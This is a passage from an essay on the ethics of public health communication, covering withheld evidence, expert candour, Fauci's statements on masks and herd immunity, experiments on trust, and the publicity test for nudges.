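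Mustard understood the murder but went wrong because he didn't know what Peacock knew. A health agency knows much less about 10 million strangers than Mustard knew about Peacock. Politics makes this problem worse. Joshi cites studies in which Americans thought their political opponents were more extreme than they really were, and the most politically active people were especially likely to misjudge them.

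#### Narrow experts and wide questions

Goldman wanted an expert to control the evidence. Joshi objects that real expertise is narrow, while most policy questions cross several fields. A virologist may know that a report is weak evidence about whether a vaccine is safe overall, but the same report may matter to a cardiologist, or to an economist working out how to compensate injured patients.

Virologists who consider only their own field cannot tell what the hidden report would have shown people about other questions. But if they try to judge those questions themselves, they become what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassers, experts who pass judgement outside their own field. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, did this when he wrongly claimed that high doses of vitamin C could cure cancer.

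Joshi doubts that generalists can solve this problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts on world politics predicted events no better than lay people did. The better forecasters were more tentative, so the people most confident about hiding evidence may be the least qualified to do it. In an earlier paper, Croce also argued against Goldman that knowing the subject does not entitle someone to interfere, and proposed an account based on the interferer's virtues instead.

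An agency could catch some of the spillovers by assembling a panel from many fields. But the panel still wouldn't know what each reader already knew, which was Mustard's problem.

#### Could the spillovers be good?

Hiding evidence might also improve people's beliefs about other questions. Readers who overreact to the report might also come to distrust the measles vaccine, and the agency would prevent that mistake too by hiding the report. The good and bad effects on other beliefs might cancel out.

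The first of Joshi's two replies is that people can usually see where new evidence points. They know that wet streets suggest rain and tears suggest unhappiness, even if they misjudge some questions badly. So withholding a piece of evidence will usually leave them worse informed about other things. This is plausible for everyday matters but less certain for a technical report, because people who misread the report on one medical question may well misread it on a related one.

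Joshi's other reply is that anyone who withholds evidence is morally responsible for the harm this causes, even if withholding it also has good side effects. Similarly, someone who paints a beautiful mural and pours the leftover paint into a lake cannot excuse the pollution by pointing to the mural. This argument puts the burden on the agency, but publishing can also cause harm that the agency foresees. If officials release an alarming report without explanation, knowing that people will refuse a useful vaccine because of it, they too bear some responsibility.

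Joshi accepts that experts may sometimes withhold evidence safely if they know a field well and can predict that the effects will stay within that field. A maths teacher explaining long division probably meets this condition.

### Version D in numbers

Joshi does not say how large a spillover must be before withholding does more harm than good. We can work this out for version D using the following invented figures.

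Suppose that before seeing the report, people reasonably think there is a 10% chance that the flu vaccine does more harm than good. How much the report should change their minds depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely such a report would be if the vaccine were harmful on balance than if it were not. Say the correct ratio is 1.5. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. But the report is frightening, and people treat it as if the ratio were 9, so their odds become 9 to 9, or 50%.

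The report also matters to people with a certain medical condition, who initially think there is a 10% chance that the vaccine is risky for them in particular. The correct ratio for this question is 8. If they read this part of the report correctly, their odds become 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%.

| | Chance that the vaccine is harmful on balance | Chance that it is risky for someone with the condition |
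|---|---|---|
| What all the evidence supports | 14% | 47% |
| What people believe if the agency withholds the report | 10% | 10% |
| What people believe if the agency publishes it | 50% | 47% |

If the agency withholds the report, everyone is wrong by 4 points about the vaccine in general, and people with the condition are also wrong by 37 points about their own risk. If it publishes, everyone is wrong by 36 points about the vaccine in general, but nobody is wrong about the condition. Withholding the report therefore leaves people with the condition worse informed, since their errors add up to about 41 points instead of 36, but it leaves everyone else far better informed.

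If we add up each person's errors and average the totals over the population, withholding the report and publishing it give the same average error when about 85% of people have the condition. Below that share, withholding gives the smaller average error, and hardly any medical condition is that common. If 5% of people have it, the average error is about 6 points with the report withheld and 36 with it published.

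On this measure, the agency should hide the report. But if the agency has any reason to suspect that the condition matters, then under Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof it should not hide the report, because doing so leaves some people epistemically worse off.

The average also treats every point of error as equally important. With 5% of people affected, publishing gives the smaller weighted error only if a point of error about the condition counts at least 17 times as much as a point of error about the vaccine in general. That weighting may be reasonable if the vaccine could put these people in hospital, while most of those who wrongly refuse it risk only a week in bed. It is less reasonable in a bad winter, when many of those who refuse could die. Simpson, like Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij, thinks a true belief benefits people only to the extent that they are interested in the question, and people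 with the condition have an obvious interest in this one. A virologist can estimate the likelihood ratios but has no special authority to choose the weights.

The calculation also assumes that the agency knows about the condition. If it does, it can write to those patients separately. Joshi worries that the agency, like Mustard, won't know that anyone needs the report for another purpose.

The agency could also publish the report with an explanation. Joshi recommends a method that the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption, in which experts tell people about a misleading piece of evidence and explain that the research has already taken it into account. Suppose a good explanation made people treat the report as if its ratio were 3 instead of 9. They would then put the chance that the vaccine is harmful on balance at 25%, and withholding would give the smaller average error only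 if fewer than about 17% of people had the condition. If the explanation brought the ratio down to 2, they would put the chance at 18%, and publishing would be slightly more accurate even if nobody had the condition. The agency could test a few explanations on a small sample of readers before deciding whether to withhold the report from the other 10 million.

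## How honest must experts be with the public?

An agency that publishes its report of side effects still has to decide how to describe the report, and that description can fall short of the whole truth in several ways. Critics tend to call every one of them a lie, which makes it hard to tell serious faults from trivial ones.

Liars assert what they believe to be false. A spokesperson for the flu campaign would be lying if they announced that nobody had reacted badly to the vaccine when they knew that three people were in hospital with reactions to it.

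An expert can also mislead people using only true statements. Suppose that in a mild winter two in 100 unvaccinated people catch flu, compared with one in 100 vaccinated people. An agency can truthfully say that the vaccine halves the risk, but it misleads readers if it chooses that wording because it expects them to imagine a much larger benefit. Some people think this is less bad than lying because readers draw the false conclusion themselves. That is a poor excuse for experts, because their readers usually can't tell which conclusions are safe to draw.

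Experts overstate certainty when they present a likely claim as a settled one. For example, an agency might promise protection "all winter" after a trial that followed people for two months. The promise may come true, but readers will overestimate how much anyone knows.

A fair simplification leaves out only what would make no difference to a sensible listener. For example, "Wash your hands for twenty seconds" leaves out that nineteen seconds is nearly as good, but nobody would feel cheated on learning this.

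### John's argument against a duty of openness

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), Stephen John disagrees with most people's assumption that scientists should avoid everything on this list except fair simplification. He argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. A basic duty is, roughly, one that holds whether or not keeping it does any good.

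Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, reconstructs John's argument before attacking it. John starts from how lay people learn from science. They can't check the evidence, so they assume first that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists to agree on a claim only when it meets scientific standards, and second that a claim which meets those standards is worth accepting. Someone who doubts climate science usually shares the second assumption but suspects that politics or money has corrupted the institutions.

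If this is how people learn, a spokesperson's private beliefs hardly matter. A creationist biology teacher who teaches evolution accurately is insincere, but the pupils learn what they should. Similarly, a scientist who privately expects a disaster should not announce it as a finding before other scientists have reviewed the evidence.

John's argument against transparency depends on what he calls the public's false philosophy of science. For example, many people think good scientists never cling to a theory, but a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until someone can test it properly. People who see how scientists really work may therefore stop trusting research that deserves their trust.

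John makes a similar argument about honesty. Politicians and the public want clear answers and may see an admission of uncertainty as incompetence. John imagines a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking, because that will bring the villagers out. The villagers are wrong about the number of wolves but right that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading.

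He still accepts that honesty should be the default and that openness might strengthen trust in the long run. He also proposes a rule against "wishful speaking", which means making poorly established claims to serve a goal other than knowledge. The rule would forbid an official from calling a vaccine safe before the evidence was good enough, just to keep vaccination rates up.

#### The leaked emails

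John's main example is the release of emails between climate scientists, many from the University of East Anglia, shortly before an international climate summit in 2009. In one, a scientist promised to keep two papers out of a UN climate report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Another described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". "Trick" meant a clever technique, and the decline was in temperatures inferred from certain tree rings, which stop matching thermometer readings after about 1960. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, agrees with John that the emails revealed no fraud and that most of the outrage came from people who misunderstood how scientists talk among themselves.

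The emails are weak evidence against openness, however, because the scientists had not chosen to be open. Someone else released their private messages, some of which discussed how to avoid giving critics information. An independent review cleared the scientists of dishonesty but criticised their lack of openness, and it found that the graph behind the "trick" was misleading because the scientists had not explained how they made it. According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, the review also urged scientists to explain their work in ways the public could follow. If the scientists had published the graph with a sentence about the tree rings, the email about it would have been much less damaging.

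### Experts who distrust the public

Moore's reply begins with a 1961 survey of American doctors, in which 90% of those who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore uses the survey to point out that experts often distrust lay people, just as lay people often distrust experts. When researchers repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% of doctors preferred to tell the patient. Patients' ability to bear bad news can hardly have changed that much in under twenty years, so many of the earlier doctors had probably underestimated it.

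Some experts are right to distrust the public's judgement, so this doesn't refute John, but it gives experts a reason to check whether their distrust is justified. The economist Dani Rodrik, whom Moore quotes, says that economists argue freely among themselves about the effects of trade agreements and then hide their doubts in public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians". Economists who never tell the public about those doubts will not find out whether the public could have coped with them.

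Moore also observes that well-leading fails if the speaker admits to it and works only on people who already trust the speaker. John's own example, though, is a public that has become suspicious. If people already suspect experts of exaggerating, more exaggeration will not win them back.

Lay people usually rely on journalists, members of parliament or campaign groups to scrutinise experts for them. During the AIDS epidemic, activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many patients trusted the activists' judgement. Moore thinks distrust can be useful because it leads people to scrutinise experts, and experts who expect scrutiny have more reason to behave well. He concedes that scrutiny can go wrong, citing an economist who argues that fund managers who must explain their strategy to clients choose strategies that sound good over ones that work.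 Clients can at least check a fund's returns at the end of the year, but the public cannot wait until 2100 to check a forecast of that year's sea levels.

Figdor thinks John assumes that people believe scientists over everyone else who claims to know. She argues that people once did, but that scientists now compete for belief with television channels, companies and strangers online, and that openness is one way to regain that priority. The *New York Times*, for instance, now tells readers how it verifies reports from a war and why it has not named a source. Her argument shows why openness might be a good strategy, but that alone would not make it a duty.

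She has a better argument about the wolves. John condemns wishful speaking because it treats people's beliefs merely as means to an end. The shepherd treats the villagers' beliefs the same way, and his ultimate goal, saving the sheep, isn't about knowledge either. A practical objection is that villagers who expect a pack may bring the wrong equipment or decide that it is too dangerous to come.

John's point about sincerity holds up best against these replies, but the problem it raises has a simple remedy. A spokesperson who disagrees with a panel can say "the panel concluded" instead of "I believe", so listeners know whose view they are hearing.

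In *To better enable others to avoid being misled*, the Canadian statistician Keith O'Rourke doubts that statisticians' institutions work as John's model requires, because different statisticians recommend such different methods. He recalls researchers who ignored his warnings about a study after a more senior statistician approved a dubious method. People who simply defer to accredited experts in such a field have no protection if they pick the wrong one.

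Kelsall (2021) argues in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* that expert authorities have a duty to be honest and open because they hold positions of public trust. This explains why people may reasonably expect more candour from a chief medical officer than from a neighbour with a medical degree.

#### Honesty in an epidemic

John's worry about uncertainty is most pressing in an epidemic, when officials have to advise people before the evidence is in. Veit, Brown and Earp (2020) argue in *In Science We Trust?* that doctors and health authorities should not sound surer than they are. They want patients to understand that a single study is more like a progress report than a final answer, and that advice will change as evidence arrives. An authority that issues advice as fact will look unreliable when it changes that advice, even if it is right to change. It can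 avoid this by explaining in advance that its advice will change with the evidence.

Hugh Desmond, writing in the same journal, warned that an expert can also be too scrupulous, because people will ignore someone who only lists what nobody knows. This is a fair objection to rambling, but an expert can briefly admit uncertainty about the evidence and still be clear about what to do, for example by saying, "We don't know how well this works, but it is cheap and safe, so please do it."

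### Falsehoods that teach

John left it unclear when a useful falsehood is permissible, and Lepoutre (2025) tries to settle this in *Educational Falsehoods*. He defends falsehoods that leave people better informed overall, which he thinks they can do by simplifying something, exaggerating its important features or making it familiar.

In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, had become very thin over Antarctica. The thin patch became known as the ozone "hole", although there was no literal hole and a referee objected to the word in the title of one scientific article. NASA then published satellite pictures that used a few blocks of colour, which made the patch look sharply separate from the rest of the layer. People immediately understood the idea of a hole in a shield, and governments soon agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

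Lepoutre defends telling the public a falsehood only when the subject is urgent and complex, the public knows little about it, and other people are actively misrepresenting it. People must also learn more from the falsehood than it hides from them. He accepts that it bypasses people's scrutiny, and that opponents are especially likely to expose it in the conditions where it would be most useful. But he argues that it still serves people's own aims, since anyone who cares about skin cancer is better off knowing about the ozone layer.

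The term "ozone hole" is probably a fair simplification, as hardly anyone would have wanted a different policy on learning that the hole was a thin patch. Lepoutre's other main example is harder to accept. Members of a scientific panel sometimes hide their disagreements so that the public will see how strong the evidence is. Suppose nine members expect the sea to rise by about 50 cm and the tenth expects 120 cm. If the panel says it expects "approximately 50 cm", that may help a voter who wonders whether climate change is real, but an engineer designing a sea wall needs to know about the 120 cm estimate.

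### The American advice on masks

Many people think American officials told a noble lie about masks in early 2020. The phrase comes from Plato's *Republic*, in which the rulers tell citizens a myth for the good of the city. A noble lie about masks would mean that officials knew masks protected the public but denied it to save them for hospitals.

Most of the criticism fell on Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact collected his early statements. On 31 January he said on television that shop-bought masks "don't keep the virus out". Two days later he told CNN that a mask might be better than nothing but did not protect completely. On 19 February, when the United States had few known cases, he told *USA Today* that people there had "absolutely no reason whatsoever to wear a mask".

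The US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, was blunter in a tweet of 29 February, reproduced in Mediaite's *Dr. Fauci Admits Feds Initially Misled About Face Masks*. He told people to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching coronavirus", and warned in the same sentence that a shortage would endanger health workers. Fauci made both points on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 8 March, saying there was no reason to be walking around with a mask and agreeing that buying them could leave too few for the people who needed them.

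In April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began recommending face coverings for nearly everyone outside the home. PolitiFact reports that the agency attributed the change to studies of transmission by people without symptoms. Scientists had suspected such transmission since January but did not know how common it was. The agency recommended cloth coverings, which hospitals did not need.

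The accusation that Fauci lied about masks rests mainly on a June interview with the financial website TheStreet. He said that masks had been "in very short supply" and that officials had wanted to keep them for health workers. This explains why officials did not recommend masks, but it does not show that Fauci thought they worked and said the opposite. Mediaite's headline nevertheless treated the remark as an admission that the government had misled people, and Lepoutre likewise writes that Fauci deliberately downplayed how well masks work.

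There is good evidence that Anthony Fauci did not lie when he advised the American public against wearing masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 5 February 2020 he gave the same advice in a private email to Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary who had written to him before a trip. He told her that masks were mainly for infected people, that the typical drugstore mask was not really effective at keeping out the virus, and that he did not recommend wearing one. The email became public in 2021 under freedom of information law.

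Calling this a "noble lie" is therefore unfair to Fauci, but he and Adams did overstate their certainty. Earlier trials of masks against flu had been inconclusive, so officials could fairly say that nobody knew whether masks protected the public, but not that masks were "NOT effective", as Adams tweeted. The shortage probably made officials more willing to speak so firmly. They could have told people that the benefit was unproven and that hospitals needed every mask in the shops. Some people would have bought masks anyway, as they did after the tweet, but officials would have had much less to take back in April.

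### The rising herd immunity threshold

Fauci's statements about herd immunity are harder to defend. A population has herd immunity when enough people are immune that an infection can't keep spreading. In the simplest model, the share who must be immune is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. That threshold is 60% if *R* is 2.5, 75% if it is 4, and 90% if it is 10. The model assumes that people mix at random and that immunity lasts, so even a precise *R* would give only a rough threshold.

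Early in the pandemic Fauci, like most experts, usually put the herd immunity threshold at 60% to 70%. By late autumn he was saying 70% to 75%, and in December he told an interviewer "75, 80, 85 percent". The *New York Times* asked him why and published his answer on 24 December 2020. He said he had given 70% to 75% when polls suggested that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60% or more would, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit", and went to 80% or 85%. He added that nobody knew the real number and that he thought it was between 70% and 90%, but that he wouldn't say 90% because he feared it might discourage people.

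A few days later he told CNN that the figures had always been estimates and that he had based the higher one on calculations and experience with measles. Both explanations may be partly true, since the newspaper also reported that new science had influenced him, but only his earlier one explains why he mentioned the polls.

Each figure Fauci gave was within or close to the range that scientists found plausible, so it would be hard to call any of them a lie. But people who hear an expert raise an estimate naturally assume that the evidence has changed. Fauci let them believe this when part of what had changed was his view of what they would accept. Misleading people for a good purpose is close to what is usually meant by a noble lie, though "misleading" is more accurate here because the numbers were defensible.

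Fauci did not need to simplify, because "somewhere between 70% and 90%, and we don't know yet" is as easy to understand as "75%". The figure also mattered little to individuals, who would get the same protection from the vaccine whatever the threshold was, though it mattered more to a governor planning when to reopen schools. Even John's rule seems to count against Fauci, since the evidence did not support an estimate as narrow as 70% to 75% and he chose it partly to encourage vaccination.

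The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, whom Lepoutre quotes, concluded from Fauci's conduct over masks that scientists "should refrain from telling noble lies; all lies, really". Lepoutre rejects this general rule but shares her qualms about that case. His own defence would not cover the herd immunity figures either, because the honest range would have informed people better.

### What candour does to trust

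*Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* points out that some advocates of openness expect it to persuade more people to be vaccinated, while others think experts owe the public openness whatever the result. Experiments can test only the first view.

In the best-known test, published in 2021, the Danish political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues ran experiments with more than 13,000 people in representative samples from the United States and Denmark. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a Covid-19 vaccine, while others read messages that openly described its good or bad features. Participants who read about the bad features were less willing to accept the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it was associated with lower trust and more belief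 in conspiracy theories.

In the experiment, candour had a drawback, but vagueness did not bring the benefits its defenders hope for. An agency with bad news about a vaccine may have to choose between vaccinating more people this month and having more people trust it next year. The experiment cannot be used to estimate how large the later benefit would be, because reading one message in a survey is very different from living through a year of official advice.

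Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust only slightly. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range barely reduced their trust in the figure or its source. A vague verbal warning that the number might be higher or lower reduced it somewhat more, but still not by much. Veit and his colleagues cite this work to support honesty about medical evidence. The findings are encouraging, but they may not apply as well to medicine, because few people feel the same way about unemployment statistics as they do about an injection.

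In a 2022 study, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed 328 British adults announcements about Covid-19 vaccines that sounded either certain or uncertain, then gave them conflicting information. People who had read the certain version reacted worse to the conflict. Another 2022 study, by John Kerr and colleagues, compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that included risks and uncertainties. For vaccines, people found the two equally trustworthy and were equally willing to be vaccinated. For nuclear power, they trusted the balanced message more, but the persuasive one won more support. On both topics, people who began neutral or opposed, the group a campaign most needs to reach, found the balanced message more trustworthy.

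Surveys support the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 265 of 763 people hesitant about the Covid-19 vaccines said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 91% of those 265 blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt that important information was missing. But people are not always right about why they hold an opinion, and some may have been sceptical already. *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust*, a German interview study, found that people want openness but react sensitively to unsettling news about side effects.

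Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) claims that institutions which limit openness to protect trust often lose it. That may well be true when people find out that information was withheld, but *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust only when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. Scientists who cared only about being trusted would therefore do best to lie about bad news. The article regards this as a serious problem and recommends teaching people that science is fallible. Its claim about bad news is hard to reconcile with Petersen's results, although people may react differently to an admission that a vaccine has side effects than to an admission that a laboratory faked its data.

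Experts should not aim to maximise public trust, because people can trust them more than their record warrants. Suppose a health agency calls 100 predictions "almost certain" over a decade, and 70 come true. If the public believes every one, the agency is highly trusted, but people are wrong about 30 of the predictions, and a campaign to raise trust further would not help. The agency could deserve more trust by making better predictions, or by saying "likely" when it means a 70% chance. Some people would then rightly trust it less than before.

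## Could the influence be made public?

An agency can tell the truth about a vaccine without disclosing how it is trying to influence people. It may not mention that it tested twenty letters and sent the most effective one, or that it booked appointments for people because many never get round to cancelling. To pass the publicity test, it would have to be able to publicly defend both these methods and its reasons for using them.

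### Kant, Rawls and *Nudge*

The test goes back to Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it could not make the principle behind it public. He reasoned that if I have to hide a plan because everyone would resist it, they must have reason to resist because the plan is unjust to them. For example, if a ruler announced that he would break treaties whenever they became inconvenient, nobody would sign one with him. Kant did not think that passing the test made an action right, because a powerful enough ruler can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

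In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls required the basic principles behind a just society's institutions to be public, so that all citizens know and accept them and know that the others do too. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adapted this idea into a rule that a government should not choose any individual policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. They argued that a government that breaks this rule treats its citizens as tools and would face embarrassment or worse if caught.

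Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, object that a government can follow this rule and still be straightforwardly paternalist, since it only has to defend its policy if that becomes necessary. An official may be willing to answer questions while taking care that nobody knows enough to ask them. Most officials can also easily imagine defending their own plans convincingly. The rule is much harder to satisfy if the agency must write and publish its defence before the campaign starts.

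The test would be too strict if it ruled out every secret. A tax office cannot tell firms when it will inspect them, but it can announce that it makes surprise inspections and explain why. Patients in a drug trial likewise agree not to be told whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. In both cases people know the rule, but not how it is being applied to them.

### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

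The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected the idea behind the test. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he defended utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Publicity can change how much happiness an act produces, for instance because other people copy it badly. Sidgwick therefore concluded that an act may be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. He thought this opinion could also do harm if it spread, so people who held it should keep it fairly quiet.

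A defender of version C, the exaggerated film about flu, could argue that if the film saves ten lives as long as nobody discovers the exaggeration, the agency should show it and keep the exaggeration secret. For Kant, this need for secrecy is evidence that the film wrongs its viewers.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected that it divides society into a small group who know the real reasons for what is done and a majority whom that group manages. The majority cannot challenge reasons they have never heard. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in 2010, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to accept that secrecy can make an act right.

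They are probably correct about what follows from that theory, but it gives a public agency little help. Suppose that viewers who discovered the exaggeration would later refuse other vaccines, and that 40 people would die as a result. The film would then do more good than harm only if the chance of discovery was below one in four. Ten million people would see it, its makers and the agency's scientists would know the true death rate, and any doctor could look it up. The officials estimating the chance of discovery would also be those who wanted to show the film. Williams's objection applies here even if only consequences matter, because when a group hides its reasons, nobody else has the chance to point out its mistakes.

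### Four things an agency could disclose

An official who promises transparency could mean very different things. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, point out that a government can, for example, be specific about the goal of a nudge but vague about its timing or technique. The table shows four things the flu agency could disclose, with a sentence it might use for each.

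| What the agency discloses | Version B: pre-booked appointment | Version C: exaggerated fear |
|---|---|---|
| That it influences people at all | "We use research on behaviour when we write to you." | "We use research on behaviour when we make films." |
| This instance of it | "We booked this appointment without asking you." | "We made this film to change what you do." |
| How it works | "Some people attend because they never get round to cancelling." | "The film makes flu look deadlier than it is." |
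| Its aim | "We want more people to be vaccinated." | "We want more people to be vaccinated." |

The agency could make three of these disclosures about the film without revealing what is wrong with it. The other, which explains how the film works, would reveal the exaggeration, and no agency could publish it and still expect the exaggeration to succeed. The corresponding disclosure about the appointment is slightly embarrassing, but many recipients would keep the booking anyway.

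Officials have a motive to disclose a nudge's aim but not how it works. De Ridder, Feitsma and colleagues (2020), in *Simple nudges that are not so easy*, report that people tend to approve of a nudge when the explanation stresses its purpose, such as helping them make a healthy choice, but are more concerned when it stresses that the nudge works unconsciously. An agency that tests several disclosures and keeps the most popular one will tend to leave out how the nudge works, which is often what a critic most needs to know.

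### Types, tokens and the watchful citizen

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) distinguishes between disclosing a type of influence and disclosing each particular use of it, which he calls a token. A government discloses the type by announcing that it will use certain psychological techniques to improve public health. It discloses the token by putting up a notice beside a cafeteria counter explaining that the salads come first because diners tend to take what they see first.

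Bovens thinks that disclosing the type of influence is not enough. He imagines a government that tries to reduce obesity by inserting pictures of people happily eating carrots into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. Even if the government announced that it used subliminal images, viewers would have no way of knowing which images it was showing them. If they accepted the policy, the government could also insert advertisements for itself before the next election.

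Disclosing each individual nudge could also make nudges less effective, since they "work best in the dark", according to Bovens. In one of his examples, people buying a new car often add an expensive radio, although they would never pay that much for the same radio a day later. If someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent. A nudge that relies on a similar quirk may stop working once people understand it.

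Bovens's compromise is that the government need not announce each nudge, but a watchful person must be able to spot it, work out its purpose and raise the alarm. Subliminal images fail this test because people can't see them by looking more carefully, as they can with the arrangement of food on a cafeteria counter. Experts with special equipment could detect the images, but Bovens thinks it matters that ordinary citizens can check for themselves.

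Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, defends nudging that is suitably transparent and under democratic control. As Ivanković and Engelen explain his view, a person should be able to detect a nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort. Some people will find this easier than others, and some nudges become obvious only after they have worked. A driver who brakes for a pothole painted on the road soon realises it was a trick, and may not fall for it there again. Ivanković and Engelen think noticing afterwards is not good enough for weighty decisions, such as buying a house. The same seems true of an injection, which nobody can undo.

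A watchful citizen also sees only the messages they receive. Someone who studies their flu letter closely may notice that it plays on guilt, but they cannot see the nineteen letters the agency rejected or know that their neighbour's letter plays on fear. The agency could solve this by publishing every version it sends and stating who received each one.

De Marco and Douglas (2023) argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that spotting a nudge and resisting it are at best weakly connected. For example, a diner who dislikes fish will leave it on the counter wherever the cafeteria puts it, even without noticing the arrangement. This weakens the argument that people need transparency to protect their own choices, but not the argument that citizens need it to hold officials to account, since they cannot complain about a technique they do not know about.

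### Hansen and Jespersen's classification

Thaler and Sunstein also object to subliminal advertising, even if the advertiser announces it, because it is invisible and so nobody can monitor it. Hansen and Jespersen reply that this standard would rule out some of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend, such as the stripes painted across a dangerous bend on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago, which make drivers feel that they are speeding up. Few drivers would notice how the stripes affect them. Hansen and Jespersen see a paradox, since a planner who knows about such effects must either ignore them and leave drivers in more danger, or use them and break the rule. The paradox is less serious than it looks, because the city could use the stripes and explain them on a sign or in a published plan, and a driver who read the explanation would probably still want to slow down.

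Their own proposal is to classify nudges by whether they work through automatic responses or reflection, and by whether the person being nudged could reasonably be expected to work out, from the nudge itself, what it is for and how it works. In *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, Hansen later added that people should also be able to work out who is behind it.

| | Transparent | Not transparent |
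|---|---|---|
| Works through reflection | "Look right" painted on a London street | A doctor's choice to describe a risk as "90% survival" |
| Works automatically | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Registering everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out |

Hansen and Jespersen regard the nudges in the right-hand column as manipulative and worry least about nudges like street signs. A sign that prompts people to think leaves them free to disagree in practice as well as in principle. The music works whether or not passengers think about it, but they can easily tell why the airline is playing it.

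The classification depends on both the technique and how people encounter it. An opt-out register of organ donors and a printer that prints on both sides unless the user changes the setting are both defaults. Hansen and Jespersen call the printer transparent because users are bound to notice the result. Many people never learn that they are on the organ register. The appointment in version B is more like the printer if it arrives in a letter with a clear explanation and a number for cancelling. It would be more like the register if the agency put the booking on a medical record that patients rarely read.

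The film in version C would belong in the same category as the doctor's wording, at least for viewers who think carefully about the false death rate before deciding. Careful thought does not protect them, because the agency has given them a figure it knows is wrong.

### What happens when people are told

If nudges work best when people are unaware of them, telling people about them should weaken them. *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with advance directives, which state what medical treatment people would want if they became too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50. The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another. They filled in a hypothetical directive covering five treatments, such as a feeding tube. Some received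 a form with the answers that put comfort first already ticked, and others received one with the answers that prolonged life already ticked.

Among people who had no warning, 47% of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30% when prolonging life was, a difference of 17 percentage points. Another group learned beforehand that the researchers were studying defaults and that other participants had the opposite one. Their figures were 51% and 41%, a difference of about 10 points. The researchers also told the unwarned group about the defaults afterwards and gave them a fresh form with nothing ticked. The difference was still 11 points.

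The default affected people's choices about the details of their care, where they probably had less settled views, but not their broad goals. More than three-quarters preferred comfort whichever form they had.

Loewenstein and colleagues present these results as good news, because an agency can disclose a default without losing its effect. But the results also give reason to doubt that disclosure protects autonomy. Ivanković and Engelen note that if a nudge still works after disclosure, either people endorse its aim or they find it hard to resist. The researchers assigned the defaults at random and told participants that others had the opposite one, so participants had no reason to take theirs as advice. Many of those who followed their default probably exercised little control over the decision, even though they knew about the default. However, the stakes were hypothetical, and someone filling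 in a real directive might think harder.

*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with real money. The researchers gave €10 each to 498 students, at first in Rotterdam and later also in Hamburg. Each student could give some of it to a fund that buys and retires permits to emit carbon dioxide. Students who saw no suggested amount gave €1.82 on average. Those who saw a default of €8 gave €2.95, although only about one in eight accepted the full €8.

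Other students saw the same default with one of three messages: a warning that the default might influence their decision, an explanation that its purpose was to encourage larger donations, or both. Average donations were €3.04, €2.92 and €2.85 respectively, so disclosure made no detectable difference. In the Rotterdam sessions, it also did not make students feel angrier or more threatened. About 40 students saw each of the two messages that mentioned the purpose, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

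Disclosure can even make a default more effective. In experiments reported in *Transparency effects on policy compliance* (Paunov, Wänke and Vogel, 2018), fewer people opted out of a default when its designer explained it at the outset. The results suggested that people given no explanation might see the designer as less sincere and feel deceived.

The evidence on whether disclosure makes people feel more in control is mixed. In *Is a transparent nudge a better one?* (Behavioural Public Policy Blog, August 2026), Robin Cuypers describes an experiment in which 1,916 people chose a dish from an imaginary restaurant menu. Most saw a menu that highlighted sustainable dishes by putting them in a separate frame and labelling them "chef's choice". This made people more likely to pick one, but they felt slightly less autonomous than people who saw a plain menu. Some participants also read a message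 disclosing that the menu was meant to influence them, what it was meant to achieve, how it worked, or all of these. None of the messages significantly changed what people chose or how autonomous they felt.

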